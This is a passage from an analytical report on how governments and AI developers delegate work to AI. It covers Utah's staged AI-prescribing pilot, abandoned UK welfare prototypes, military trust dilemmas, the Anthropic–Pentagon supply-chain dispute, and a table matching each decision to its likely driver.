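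Utah has permitted a more formal delegation, though not of the state's own work. Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026) reports that the state lets a company's AI system prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. These stages give the state several points at which it can stop while there are still plenty of doctors who can do the work.

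Governments have also abandoned AI projects. The Guardian reported in January 2025 that British ministers had dropped at least six AI prototypes for the welfare system, including one meant to speed up disability payments. This was easy because the prototypes had not yet replaced the people who did the work, so it is weak evidence that a government could reverse a delegation it had come to depend on.

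None of these cases has to be explained by expectations. A welfare office saves as much by automating a form whether or not other countries automate theirs, so complementarity is weak. Change is more likely to come in steps in government than in most markets, because one minister's decision can change a whole agency at once.

Military tasks are different because a rival's choice directly affects the payoff from delegating. If one side's systems select targets or respond to attacks in seconds, the other side is at a greater disadvantage if it keeps a person in every decision. The two sides may then face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers restraint only if the other also holds back, or delegating may be each side's best choice whatever the other does. Secrecy makes it harder to tell which situation they are in and harder to sustain mutual restraint, as hidden capabilities do for developers.

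The best-documented military dispute of 2026 is over who may set limits on the military's use of AI. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026) reports that an appeals court upheld the designation in September by two votes to one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

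The case shows that the government wants to keep the option of delegating such tasks, not that it has delegated them. It also shows that rejecting a supplier is different from reducing reliance, since a state can switch to another supplier and rely on it just as heavily, which leaves *x* unchanged.

### Which mechanism fits each decision

AI developers don't need to coordinate to use more AI in research, because each company already gains from doing so. A joint move to restraint is the best candidate for an expectation-driven switch anywhere in the delegation to AI, because there are few developers, they can see one another's announcements, and several have asked for terms that would bind everyone. Confidence in this judgment is only moderate, because developers could make the same statements in a race where each does best by going ahead, whatever the others do.

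| Decision | Best-fitting explanation | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Developers use AI more in research | Each company's own present gains | A company that expands this use at a loss because it expects rivals to do so |
| Developers hold back together | Expectation-driven switching | A company that goes ahead although its rivals have verifiably slowed down |
| Oversight of AI research falls behind | A lag, with rate-induced tipping possible | Evidence that oversight improves more slowly as the gap grows |
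| States automate administration | Own savings, with sudden political decisions | Agencies that can no longer staff the work themselves |
| States automate military decisions | Trust dilemma or dominance, still undecided | Verified restraint by one state, and its rivals' response |

If developers all switch to restraint at once, the timing may not show that a change in expectations caused the switch. A serious accident could raise every company's estimate of the risk enough to make racing unprofitable, and the companies might announce their slowdown on the same day. To tell the two causes apart, an observer would need to know whether any company would have slowed down without the others.
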